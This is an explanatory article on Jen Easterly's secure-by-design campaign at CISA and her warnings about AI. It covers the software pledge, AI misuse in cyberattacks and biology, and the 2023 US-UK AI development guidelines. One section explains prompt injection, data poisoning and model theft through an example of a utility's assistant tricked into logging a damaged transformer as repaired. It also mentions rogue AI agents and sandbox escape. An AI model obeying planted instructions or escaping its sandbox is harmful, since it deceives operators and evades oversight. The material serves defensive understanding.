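# Jen Easterly on AI security risks and secure-by-design AI

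## What did Jen Easterly mean by "secure by design"?

Jen Easterly is an American cybersecurity executive who directed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from July 2021 to January 2025. She spent twenty years as an Army officer, held senior posts at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, and helped set up US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks. She also worked at the White House twice, the second time as President Obama's senior director for counterterrorism, and then led the bank Morgan Stanley's preparations for cyberattacks and other disruptions. RSAC, which runs the annual security conference of the same name, announced her as its chief executive on 15 January 2026.

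Easterly's best-known idea is that software should be "secure by design", meaning that its maker builds it from the start to have few flaws that attackers can exploit, and takes responsibility for its customers' security. A related term, "secure by default", means that the product is safe as delivered, with its protections switched on at no extra charge. When a maker fixes an exploitable flaw, or vulnerability, after release, the customer usually has to install the fix, called a patch, and stays exposed until then. Easterly objected to makers shipping flaws and leaving customers to do the repairs and bear the losses. From 2023 she applied the same objection to AI.

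### A voluntary agency

CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security. Easterly described its work to Congress on 27 April 2023, in a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *CISA 2025* (2023). The agency defends the civilian federal government's networks and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power, water, transport, communications and hospitals. Private companies and local authorities run most of that infrastructure, and CISA mostly cannot give them orders. She told the members that CISA does no law enforcement or intelligence work and is "a voluntary agency at the end of the day".

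CISA did have some compulsory powers. It could issue a subpoena to find out who owned a vulnerable system and warn them, and it was drafting rules under a new law that requires critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. But Easterly did not want CISA to be seen as a regulator. She said its "secret sauce" was that companies saw it as a trusted partner with no power to punish them. She was asking software makers to change how they do business, and CISA could not force them to.

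### The Carnegie Mellon speech

Easterly set out her argument at length in *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, a speech at Carnegie Mellon University on 27 February 2023. She called cyber intrusions "a symptom, rather than a cause" of the country's weakness, which she blamed on unsafe technology products. She described China's hacking programme as larger than those of all other major nations combined, but argued that attackers get in through defects that makers could have avoided. That year she and Eric Goldstein, who led CISA's cybersecurity work, also wrote an essay on the subject for *Foreign Affairs*.

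Easterly explained why buyers accept insecure software with a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. "Normalization of deviance" is when people break their own safety rules so often that they stop noticing. On this account, software buyers have come to see it as normal that products arrive with dozens or thousands of defects, and that small firms and households, who know least about the threat, carry most of the burden of defence. Easterly's example was "Patch Tuesday", the monthly release of software fixes, which the industry treats as routine. She also used the idea of an "accident boundary", the level of risk past which an organisation has an accident. A company can train its staff and buy security tools to stay away from that boundary, but no reasonable amount of training or money will help if the product's design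 puts the company there to begin with.

The speech's title plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about the built-in dangers of cars, and Easterly's main analogy is also to cars. For the first half of the twentieth century, people blamed crashes on bad drivers. Later they held manufacturers more responsible, and seat belts, airbags and crumple zones became standard. Easterly saw the same early mistake when people blame a hacked company for missing a patch without asking why the product needed so many patches.

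She drew three principles for manufacturers from this:

- The burden of safety should never fall on the customer alone, and makers must take ownership of their customers' security outcomes.
- Makers should practise "radical transparency" about their products' flaws, and accept accountability for what they sell.
- Company leaders should make safe products an explicit goal and publish a plan for getting there.

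The analogy with cars is loose because attackers, unlike road hazards, search for weak points and adapt to new defences. A single safety feature in software may therefore protect less, and for less time, than a seat belt. The remedy Easterly pressed hardest addresses this problem well because it removes a whole family of flaws at once.

### Memory safety and defaults

That remedy concerns how programs use memory. A program keeps its working data in blocks of memory, and C and C++ rely on the programmer to keep the program within the right block. If a programmer sets aside room for 100 characters and forgets to check the length of the input, an attacker can send 300. The extra characters overwrite whatever is next to the block, and an attacker who chooses them well can take control of the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go, Python and Java prevent this kind of error, either by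 checking each memory access as the program runs or by rejecting code that breaks memory-safety rules before it runs.

Easterly said that around two-thirds of known vulnerabilities are memory safety flaws. She gave no source for the figure, and the share must depend on which software is counted, since a web application written in Java will have few memory errors but may have plenty of other kinds. Her evidence that memory-safe languages prevent these flaws came from Google. Android 13 was the first version of Google's phone operating system in which most of the new code was in a memory-safe language, and Google had found no memory safety vulnerabilities in Android's Rust code. That code was fairly new and may have had undiscovered flaws, but finding none is still striking if, as she said, this kind of flaw accounts for most known vulnerabilities.

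Easterly imagined a world in 2030 in which such flaws had almost disappeared. To get there, she asked universities to teach memory-safe languages and include security in every programming course. At the time, only one of the top twenty US undergraduate computer science programmes, at UC San Diego, required a security course for graduation. These changes would improve new code, but the harder task is rewriting the C and C++ already in use, and she later looked to AI for that.

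Easterly based her case for secure defaults on multifactor authentication (MFA), a login that requires something beyond the password, such as a code from the user's phone. Apple reported that 95% of its iCloud users had MFA, while Twitter reported fewer than 3% of its users and Microsoft about a quarter of its business customers. Easterly attributed Apple's figure to its turning MFA on by default, whereas users elsewhere had to look for it. These figures from early 2023 are self-reported, and the companies' customers and products differ in other ways. But it is hard to explain the gap of more than 90 points between Apple and Twitter by the caution of Apple's customers.

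### Who should make the makers change, and who pays

The market will not fix unsafe products on its own if buyers have grown used to them, and Easterly proposed several ways for government to push companies to make safer ones. She rated government purchasing among the most effective. The federal government buys a great deal of software and can require security in its contracts, as President Biden's May 2021 executive order had begun to do.

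Her proposals on liability would change more. Software makers commonly disclaim responsibility for damage in their contracts, and she wanted legislation to stop this and to set a higher standard of care for software in certain critical infrastructure. Her precedent was Takata, whose defective airbags killed more than 30 people, often after minor collisions. Takata was held responsible for the defect even though driver error may have caused the crash. She accepted that nobody can prevent every vulnerability, so to keep the scheme fair, a "safe harbour" would shield companies that develop and maintain their products securely. The hardest question, who decides what counts as secure development, remains open.

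She also wanted transparency, including a "software bill of materials", which lists the components in a product so that customers can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. She saw regulation as one of the tools, though "not a panacea".

At the April 2023 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, Representative Troy Carter of Louisiana objected that shifting responsibility to software makers could raise the price of software and hurt the industry's competitiveness. He asked what microeconomic model the department had for dealing with those effects. Easterly could not say and offered to follow up. She said she did not want to have to teach her 90-year-old mother to turn on multifactor authentication, and that she would rather "pay it at the front end" for a safe product than suffer a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand money. Carter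 shared her view but said the extra charge could be a deal-breaker for people on fixed incomes or out of work, and Easterly fully agreed.

At Carnegie Mellon, Easterly had said that safety features should come without added cost, but she conceded to Carter that the basic price may include that cost. The argument for accepting a higher price is that insecure software already costs money and often harms people who never chose it, such as the patients of a hospital that has to turn ambulances away. That is a reasonable argument for moving the cost into the price, but Easterly had no estimate of how much more a low-income buyer would pay.

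### The pledge of 2024

CISA had no power to compel companies, so it asked them for voluntary commitments. On 8 May 2024 it launched the *Secure by Design Pledge* with 68 companies. The signatories, makers of business software, promised to make a good-faith effort to work towards seven goals within a year of signing.

- More customers using multifactor authentication
- Fewer default passwords, the kind that every copy of a product shares
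- Fewer vulnerabilities of at least one whole class, such as memory errors
- More customers installing patches, for instance through automatic updates
- A published policy that lets outside researchers test products and report flaws without fear of a lawsuit
- Fuller and faster entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities
- Better records for customers, so that they can see whether someone has broken in

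Companies could choose which products to start with. The pledge has no legal force, and CISA neither enforces nor verifies it. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* contrasted the pledge with Britain's use of legislation to get rid of default passwords in smart devices. Easterly defended the pledge by saying that customers would be able to see which vendors took security seriously.

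By autumn 2024, 248 companies had signed CISA's secure-by-design pledge, according to The Record's interview *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* lists 267. Cable, who helped lead the programme, knew of "maybe 15 or so" reports with concrete, measurable progress at the six-month mark, when the signers still had at least half their time left. CISA did not plan to remove companies that did nothing. It would link to each company's progress report on a public page, so readers could see which companies had not reported, and it hoped to find a civil-society group to judge progress independently.

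Some of the results were substantial. Chris Betz, security chief of Amazon Web Services, told The Record that since April 2024, nearly 700,000 customers had enrolled in MFA for the first time. Microsoft began requiring MFA for its Azure cloud service and two related products in October 2024. Fortinet, which sells network security equipment, turned on automatic updates for its entry-level devices and said that customers were installing more patches as a result. Okta, which manages logins for other companies, had 91% of its customers' administrators on MFA and was aiming for 100%.

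It is unclear how much of this the pledge caused. Amazon's count starts before the launch, and Betz said the company was already "well aligned" with the goals on the day it signed. Fortinet had already met many of them. Microsoft was in the middle of its own security overhaul after heavy criticism. The numbers also come from the companies and measure protections adopted, not break-ins prevented. The pledge's most likely effect is the modest one Cable described, that firms made improvements sooner than they would have otherwise. The signers were also "a very small fraction" of the world's developers, according to Jon Clay of the security firm Trend Micro.

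Near the end of her term, Easterly wrote in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem* that software was still in its "before seat belts" era. Her evidence was that ten of the 13 defects that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had called "unforgivable" in 2007 were among its 25 most dangerous software weaknesses in 2024. The ranking shows that mistakes programmers have known how to avoid since 2007 were still among the worst, but not whether the total number of flaws has gone up or down, since it always lists 25.

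The people who ran the programme then left. Cable departed at the end of the Biden administration, and Cybersecurity Dive reported in April 2025 that the programme's two other senior advisers, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, had taken the Trump administration's resignation offer. But in September 2026 CISA was again arguing for eliminating recurring weaknesses at the source and moving the burden to software makers, according to Zorz (2026), in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*.

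Liability was the strongest proposal, but during Easterly's tenure Congress passed no law to stop software makers from disclaiming responsibility by contract. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) announced a non-profit that November to continue the work. They wrote that the industry's incentives still reward speed to market over customer safety, and that the burden still falls on those least able to bear it.

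## Why did she call AI the most powerful weapon of the century?

Easterly began warning publicly about AI five weeks after the Carnegie Mellon speech. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, and the largest technology companies were rushing to release rivals. She gave her warning at five events between 3 April and 31 May 2023 and added to it as she went.

### Five warnings in two months

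Speaking to journalists on 3 April, she said that nuclear weapons were arguably the most powerful technology of the last century and that AI is the most powerful of this one. According to the National Press Foundation's *CISA Chief* (2023), she said that the governments that built nuclear weapons had an incentive to keep them safe, whereas the incentives in AI are "all about maximization of profit and business competition".

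Three days later she spoke at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. The Record's *CISA director* quotes her there calling AI "the biggest issue that we're going to deal with this century". She described the same mistake recurring throughout the history of computing. The internet's designers gave no thought to security, which she called its "original sin". Software makers did the same, and a multibillion-dollar security industry grew up to add protection afterwards. Social media companies then "moved fast and broke things", harming children's mental health. Now, she said, companies were deploying AI "without any legal barriers, without any regulation".

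Easterly applied the secure-by-design argument to AI, but she also feared what people would do with an AI system that worked as its maker intended. Fixing flaws does not prevent such misuse. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that she spoke of terrorists, criminals and hostile states weaponising cyber, genetic engineering and biotechnology.

At the House subcommittee hearing on 27 April, Representative Mike Ezell of Mississippi asked Easterly to name the greatest cybersecurity threat facing Congress. She named two "epoch-defining" threats, China and AI. Representative Eric Swalwell of California asked about "zero-click" attacks, which take over a phone or computer when a message arrives, even if the owner never opens it. He wanted to know whether AI would make these expensive attacks much cheaper. "I don't have a technical study on that, but I would assume so," she said.

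At Vanderbilt University on 5 May, Easterly asked her audience to imagine how-to guides and "auto-generated shopping lists" that would help terrorists and criminals develop cyber, chemical and biological weapons, according to CyberScoop's *Top US cyber official warns AI may be the ‘most powerful weapon’*. She said one person would use AI to plan a dinner party, and another would use it to plan a terror attack or make "shockingly realistic deep fakes" (fabricated video or audio of real people). She noted that the 2024 election would come soon after the likely release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-5. The consequences of putting speed before security had so far been "pretty steep but not existential", she said, but AI was "different".

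Her warnings contain four claims, and each needs its own evidence. She said AI helps criminals and states attack computers, helps terrorists work towards chemical and biological weapons, and produces fakes that can disrupt elections. She also said companies are releasing it before anyone has examined the consequences.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Easterly compares AI to nuclear weapons to make an argument about incentives. A very powerful weapon is tolerable only if whoever controls it has a reason to prevent its use. Governments controlled nuclear weapons and, as Easterly told the Atlantic Council, had a disincentive to use them, whereas the companies that control AI make money by getting it to as many customers as possible. AI therefore lacks the restraint that worked for nuclear weapons, and laws have to provide it.

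She was right about the companies' incentives. A company that sells access to an AI model earns money from every user but bears only part of the damage if one of them uses the model in an attack. Software makers are in the same position.

The comparison is weaker for nuclear weapons. Government control did not prevent the United States from dropping two atomic bombs in 1945, when no other country could retaliate with its own. Fear of retaliation better explains the restraint that followed, but it works poorly against criminals and terrorists, who are harder to identify and may have little to lose. Easterly's list of dangerous users also included governments, with China at the top. If government control were enough to make a weapon safe, she would have had less reason to worry about China's AI than about OpenAI's.

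AI is also harder to control than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials that a state can guard, and it has no everyday use. Anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them, and any rule meant to keep terrorists from using a model still has to let millions of ordinary people use it.

Governments have become more involved than they were in 2023. By June 2026 the US government had imposed export controls and a licence requirement on Fable 5, then the latest model from the AI company Anthropic, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. The government can evidently treat a commercial model somewhat like a weapon.

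Representative Carlos Gimenez of Florida raised a different objection at the April hearing. He accepted that AI could be "incredibly destructive" but said the United States could not slow down, because its adversaries would not, and a lead in military AI would give them a huge advantage. He thought only AI could defend against AI, and he asked whether the government was developing it. Easterly replied that she was "not an AI technical expert" but knew that a lot of work was under way on both defence and offence. She then returned to the misuse that worried her and to the nuclear comparison.

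That did not answer Gimenez. Easterly came closer a few minutes later, when she told Swalwell that China was introducing AI with "a huge amount of regulation" and the United States was not. If she was right, a country can regulate AI and still compete in it. But Gimenez was worried about military AI, and rules for Chinese companies are not evidence that China's armed forces are holding back.

### What she asked for

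Easterly said at Vanderbilt that she favoured "smart use of regulation" and that safety need not hinder innovation. She had told the Atlantic Council she was thinking about "certain controls" on how AI spreads, and she told the House subcommittee that the country should look hard at who can get access to it. She did not say in any of these reported remarks which models a law should cover or who would enforce it.

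On 30 May 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google's AI research lab, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. VOA's *Key US Official Calls for Tech Companies to 'Do Something' About AI* reports that Easterly responded the next day at an event held by the news site Axios. If the signatories really believed that, she said, "let's come together and do something about it". She asked them to consider regulating themselves while the government worked on a legal framework, and to "think about what you can do to slow this down".

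Her challenge to the signatories was fair, since some of them ran the companies that built the technology. But it conflicted with her own argument. She had spent two months saying that profit and competition push AI companies to move too fast, and a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. By that reasoning, self-regulation could only be a stopgap, which is how she presented it.

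Her answer neither endorsed nor disputed the risk of extinction. Many researchers who take that risk seriously worry that AI systems might themselves act against human wishes. In Easterly's examples, a person always decides to do the harm and the AI helps. Keeping a model away from terrorists or protecting it from thieves reduces misuse, but neither helps if a well-meaning user gives the model an ordinary task and it does something dangerous on its own.

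### A calmer year

*The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security* (Easterly, 2024), her written testimony to a House committee, describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had infiltrated American infrastructure to be able to disrupt it in a conflict. Easterly wrote that Chinese hackers were "almost certainly capable" of attacks that could interrupt services such as oil and gas pipelines and railways. Groups like Volt Typhoon often got in through defects in technology products, and her long-term remedy was secure design. The testimony, dated 31 January, does not mention AI, although nine months earlier she had named China and AI together as the defining threats of the age. She may have been just as worried about AI as before, but the most alarming campaign she could document did not need it, because it relied on ordinary flaws and skilled people.

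Her comments on AI and the 2024 election were also measured. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay, she, Kansas's chief election official Scott Schwab and her election security adviser at CISA, Cait Conley, argued that AI "won't introduce fundamentally new risks in the 2024 election" (quoted in SecureWorld) but would make existing ones worse. In April 2024 she told an audience at the University of Virginia that she was "not as freaked out as everybody seems to be about generative AI", the kind that produces text, images and sound. She explained in the conversation, which the Washington AI Network (2024) recorded, that AI would help attackers tailor deceptive emails to individuals, but that election officials already had the defences against those emails in place.

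Her view changed less than these statements suggest, because in 2023 she was talking about AI as a whole over decades, and in 2024 about one election whose voting machines were not connected to the internet. She also still wanted laws. In June 2024 she warned of "unimaginable harm" if legislators let AI developers act with "complete impunity", and said that companies' voluntary promises to fight deepfakes were not enough, according to IT Brew's *Voluntary agreements to fight deepfakes aren’t enough, CISA chief warns* (2024). She had launched her own voluntary pledge for software makers a month earlier.

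Events mostly supported the calmer view. On election night, Conley told reporters that AI had increased the scale and sophistication of foreign influence campaigns without creating new security concerns (Livesay, 2024, *CISA's Conley*). According to PBS's *Security official reiterates 'free, fair and safe' election* (2024), reporters pressed Easterly that night about a disruption that didn't require AI, a wave of bomb threats in dozens of counties. In a statement the next day, Easterly said there was "no evidence of any malicious activity that had a material impact" on election infrastructure (CISA, 2024). Her statement covers the systems used for voting and counting, but not whether fakes changed anyone's mind or kept anyone from voting.

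There was at least one serious attempt to keep people at home. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, automated phone calls imitating President Biden's voice urged people not to vote. The fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute. Easterly was right that such fakes would be cheap and convincing, though an American political operative commissioned this one. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* later concluded that the worst predictions for the year, such as AI-assisted attacks on election infrastructure, did not come true, but that deepfakes are eroding trust in elections. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, likewise warned against mistaking the quiet of 2024 for stability. Easterly had expected GPT-5 before the general election,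 but it came out nine months afterward.

She had also begun to talk more about AI as a help to defenders. In 2023 she told Swalwell she was a former "big tech optimist" turned "tech realist", and granted only that the optimists were "probably" right about defensive AI. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, she told reporters that "we've put a lot of resources into optimizing the use of AI for defense" (Mitchell, 2024, *Easterly sees artificial intelligence as key to cyber defense*).

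### AI in real cyberattacks

Easterly had little evidence for her claim about cyberattacks when she first made it. At the time, The Record cited a team from the security firm Claroty that had used ChatGPT to write some of the code for an entry that won $123,500 in a hacking competition, but the team members were experts who already knew how to attack the system.

The evidence is much better now. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described two real cases in *AI and Cybersecurity*. In February 2026 an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. In June investigators found that attackers had built a laboratory of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tested malicious code against different security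 products and reported which methods escaped detection.

Both cases support her. The June laboratory automated work that skilled attackers used to do by hand. The February attacker is the kind of person she had in mind in 2023, someone who can do more with AI than their own skills would allow. But that attacker reportedly got in with passwords stolen in earlier incidents, on devices with weak passwords and no multifactor authentication. Secure defaults would have stopped much of the attack. GAO found overall that AI has magnified the reach and impact of traditional attacks, which is closer to her 2024 position than to her description of AI as the century's most powerful weapon.

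On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, wrote that the most advanced AI models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". AI already lowers the barriers for attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, according to their statement, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that the agencies had in mind hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak, which they expected to become widely available.

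The agencies published no data with this forecast, but it still carries some weight because they see attacks that the public does not. CISA's acting director was among the signatories, whose advice closely matches Easterly's. They wrote that secure by design and secure by default "must become standard practice", and admitted that their practical recommendations were not new.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

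Her claim about biological weapons is harder to test, since nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) came about as close as anyone safely could in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to attempt five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that is a common research tool. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody received a protocol or help from staff, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

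The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). AI did not help much with Easterly's "shopping lists" either. Participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and those with AI submitted their first requests sooner but were right about as often as those without it. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

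AI did seem to help a little with the earlier stages. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

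The result is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a maker of biological weapons. It is weaker evidence that AI makes no difference. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They studied only beginners, so the result doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist or a state laboratory, and they did not test chemical weapons.

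The age of the models matters even more. The volunteers used Anthropic's Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others, with GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The oldest came out about a year before Fable 5. The volunteers' models often failed at analysing genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors in that task. They caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

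The trial by Hong and colleagues also bears on Easterly's complaint that companies release AI before anyone has examined the consequences, because its volunteers got GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it to the public. Easterly exaggerated when she said there were no legal barriers, since Italy's data protection agency had temporarily banned ChatGPT under privacy law days before she spoke. But she had a point about testing, and still does. GAO found in November 2026 that there were still no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in cyberattack or defence. In biology, developers rely heavily on written tests, but Hong and colleagues concluded that good scores on these tests may overstate how much a model helps in a real laboratory.

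## What do the CISA Roadmap and the US–UK Guidelines ask for?

Easterly warned mostly about people who misuse AI, but the AI policy that CISA wrote under her in 2023 was mostly about the companies that build it. The policy started from the idea that AI is software. That August, Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, a senior technical adviser there, argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is "a type of software system", so its makers owe customers the same care as any other software maker. They granted that some good practices for AI were still being developed, but wanted AI engineers to start with the ones that already existed.

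CISA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, a plan for its own work, followed in November. That month, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also issued the "Guidelines for Secure AI System Development", which advise companies. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines.

On the day of that endorsement, Easterly gave Reuters an interview, which Fox News also carried. She said people had come to accept products full of vulnerabilities that consumers were expected to patch. "We can't live in that world with AI," she said. "It is too powerful, it is moving too fast."

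### The Roadmap's five lines of effort

The Roadmap came out two weeks after President Biden signed an executive order that gave the Department of Homeland Security several AI tasks. Easterly said that AI held "immense promise" for cybersecurity but also "enormous risks", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Cybersecurity Agency Outlines Approach to AI for Cyberdefense*. CISA (2023) divided the plan into five "lines of effort", and the agency had taken some action on each by the time Easterly left in January 2025.

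| Line of effort | One commitment | Action by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in CISA's own work | Try out AI tools that find vulnerabilities in government software | Ran a pilot project |
| Assure AI systems | Write guidance on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses | Published an article on red teaming AI |
| Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | Work with AI companies on threats through a new group, JCDC.AI | Held a joint exercise on 13 June 2024 |
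| Work with partners | Write AI security guidance with other countries | Issued the Guidelines |
| Train and recruit staff | Recruit people with AI expertise | Appointed a first chief AI officer |

The exercise was the federal government's first with private companies on responding to AI security incidents, according to CISA's main web page on AI, *Artificial Intelligence*. The new chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, had led CISA's AI work since 2023.

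Most of these actions produced a document, an event or an appointment, and it is hard to tell whether any of them made a hospital or a pipeline safer. CISA planned to judge its protection of infrastructure partly by counting its own publications and meetings, but that count can rise without making a power grid any less exposed. The agency admitted in the Roadmap that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find.

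Researchers who find a flaw usually report it privately so the maker can fix it before the public hears of it. CISA also promised to take an AI vulnerability through this process as a trial. That would have been a good test of the idea that AI is ordinary software, but CISA's main page on AI lists no result.

### Three ways to attack an AI model

The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* cover all machine learning, meaning software that learns patterns from data without a programmer writing the rules. These systems have the usual software flaws and some new ones.

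Suppose that a power company builds an assistant for its engineers. It pays an AI company for access to a language model, connects the model to its maintenance records, and has it read incoming fault reports and draft work orders for repair crews. An attacker could go after the model in at least three ways:

- Prompt injection is planting text in a model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. A fake fault report could include a line telling the assistant to record a damaged transformer as repaired.
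- Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that a model learns behaviour the attacker wants. If the company trains the model further on old fault reports, someone who can edit those reports could teach it that a serious alarm is routine.
- Model theft is copying a model, either by stealing its files or by sending it many questions and using the answers to reconstruct what it does. Similar methods can recover some of the training data, which here might include a list of the grid's weak points.

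### From design to operation

The Guidelines distinguish a "provider", who develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, from a "user", who gives the system inputs and receives its outputs. The AI company is the provider of the model. The power company is a user of the model but the provider of the assistant, so it has its own duties to its engineers.

At the design stage, the power company does most of the work, because only it knows what the assistant will connect to. It should first ask whether the job needs AI. It should then work out what could happen if an attacker took over the assistant or the model behaved unexpectedly, and limit what the assistant can do based on those risks. For example, the company might let the assistant draft a work order but require an engineer to approve it, and keep the assistant disconnected from the switches that control the grid. The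 company should also check the AI company's security before buying. The AI company should make the safest settings the default and have customers opt in to riskier features.

During development, the AI company documents where its training data came from, what the model is for and how it might fail. The power company holds its suppliers to its usual security standards. It also keeps records of its data and the standing instructions it gives the model, so it can restore a clean version if someone tampers with them. If the assistant becomes essential, the power company needs a substitute ready in case a supplier falls short. Both companies should track "technical debt", the shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The agencies expect a lot of it in AI because developers work fast and have few settled standards.

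At deployment, the AI company's main job is to guard the model by protecting its files and watching for customers whose questions look like an attempt to copy it. It should also give customers good security logs at no extra charge, so they can investigate a break-in. Each company tests its own product before release, using red teaming and other methods. The power company trains the people who would respond to an incident and tells its engineers which parts of security they are responsible for.

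Once the assistant is running, the power company logs the inputs and watches for changes in the outputs. Updates are harder to manage than with ordinary software because a new version of a model may answer thousands of questions differently. The agencies want updates to install automatically by default, but they advise the AI company to treat a major update as a new product and let customers try it first. The power company then has to test its assistant again.

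At every stage, providers are expected to take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain, because users usually can't see enough of a system, or don't know enough about it, to judge its risks. This is Easterly's principle for software makers applied to AI. But when a provider cannot remove a risk, it has to tell users what risk they are accepting and advise them on how to use the product safely. If many of AI's flaws turn out to be impossible to remove, much of the responsibility goes back to the customer.

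### Is AI ordinary software?

A programmer can fix a flaw in ordinary code where it occurs. For example, if a program fails to check the length of its input, the programmer can add the check, and nobody can exploit that mistake again. But a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and there may be no single one to correct. The developer can train the model to ignore known examples of planted instructions, or filter its inputs, but an attacker can reword the instruction, and further training may change how the model behaves in other situations.

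Prompt injection is especially hard to fix because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. The power company's assistant has to read fault reports written by strangers and has no sure way to distinguish a description of a fault from an instruction. The Guidelines offer no remedy for prompt injection as thorough as the memory-safe languages Easterly recommended for memory errors.

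Lai and Spring acknowledged that the comparison with other software has limits, because some problems specific to AI remain even after engineers adopt all the standard practices. For example, altered images can make a self-driving car misbehave or hide an object from a security camera. They still argued for adopting the standard practices first, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also do so by breaking into the computer that runs it, and attackers already know how to do that. The power company gains little from a model that resists every planted instruction if its administrator's account has a weak password.

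A model's files can be an ordinary security problem, because loading one from an untrusted source can let an attacker run code on the buyer's machine. The agencies recommend scanning such files and opening them in isolation. Lai and Spring wanted the software that opens model files to be written in memory-safe languages.

This is a good argument about priorities, even if AI is a strange kind of software, but it is less reassuring about the flaws that remain after the ordinary ones are fixed. Ordinary security practice can still limit the damage from a flaw that nobody can repair. Security engineers have long given each program only the access it needs, and an assistant that needs an engineer's approval to issue a work order does much less harm when someone tricks it. This protection weakens as companies give AI systems more freedom to act, and companies often buy the systems for that freedom.

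The Guidelines are less helpful against the misuse Easterly had warned about. They tell providers to apply controls against malicious use but give little detail on how.

They also contain little about harm that a model initiates itself. Limiting the model's actions and monitoring its behaviour would help, but the agencies consider tests for safety, rather than security, "out of scope".

US agencies addressed this gap in October 2026 with two sets of voluntary advice. CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) led the first, which urges developers of the most advanced models to strengthen their "sandboxes", the sealed-off environments where they test models, so that a model cannot escape. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed advice on the subject. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies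 Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reported that the two agencies and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, listed ten practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, from preparation to reporting.

### Advice without enforcement

The 2023 documents are not binding on companies either. The Roadmap commits only CISA, and the Guidelines are recommendations, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine told clients in *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023). The agreement was between government agencies, although a statement in the British NCSC's announcement called the Guidelines "an historic agreement that developers must invest in" protecting customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed to the text, which suggests that they found the advice workable, but they did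 not promise to follow it.

Two weeks later, on 12 December 2023, a House subcommittee held a hearing on CISA's part in securing AI, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The subcommittee's leaders from both parties liked CISA's approach. The Republican chairman, Andrew Garbarino of New York, said that "at its core, AI is software" and that CISA should add AI to its existing programmes instead of creating new ones. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat, was pleased that the Roadmap "didn't seek to reinvent the wheel".

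Ian Swanson, the chief executive of the AI security company Protect AI, supported the secure-by-design principles but said that CISA's guidance "can go deeper" on how to apply them to AI. In his written testimony, he described tampering with algorithms and data as fundamentally different from conventional cyber threats. He also said it was unlikely that any company or agency could produce a full inventory of the AI models it uses, with their ingredients and the people who worked on them.

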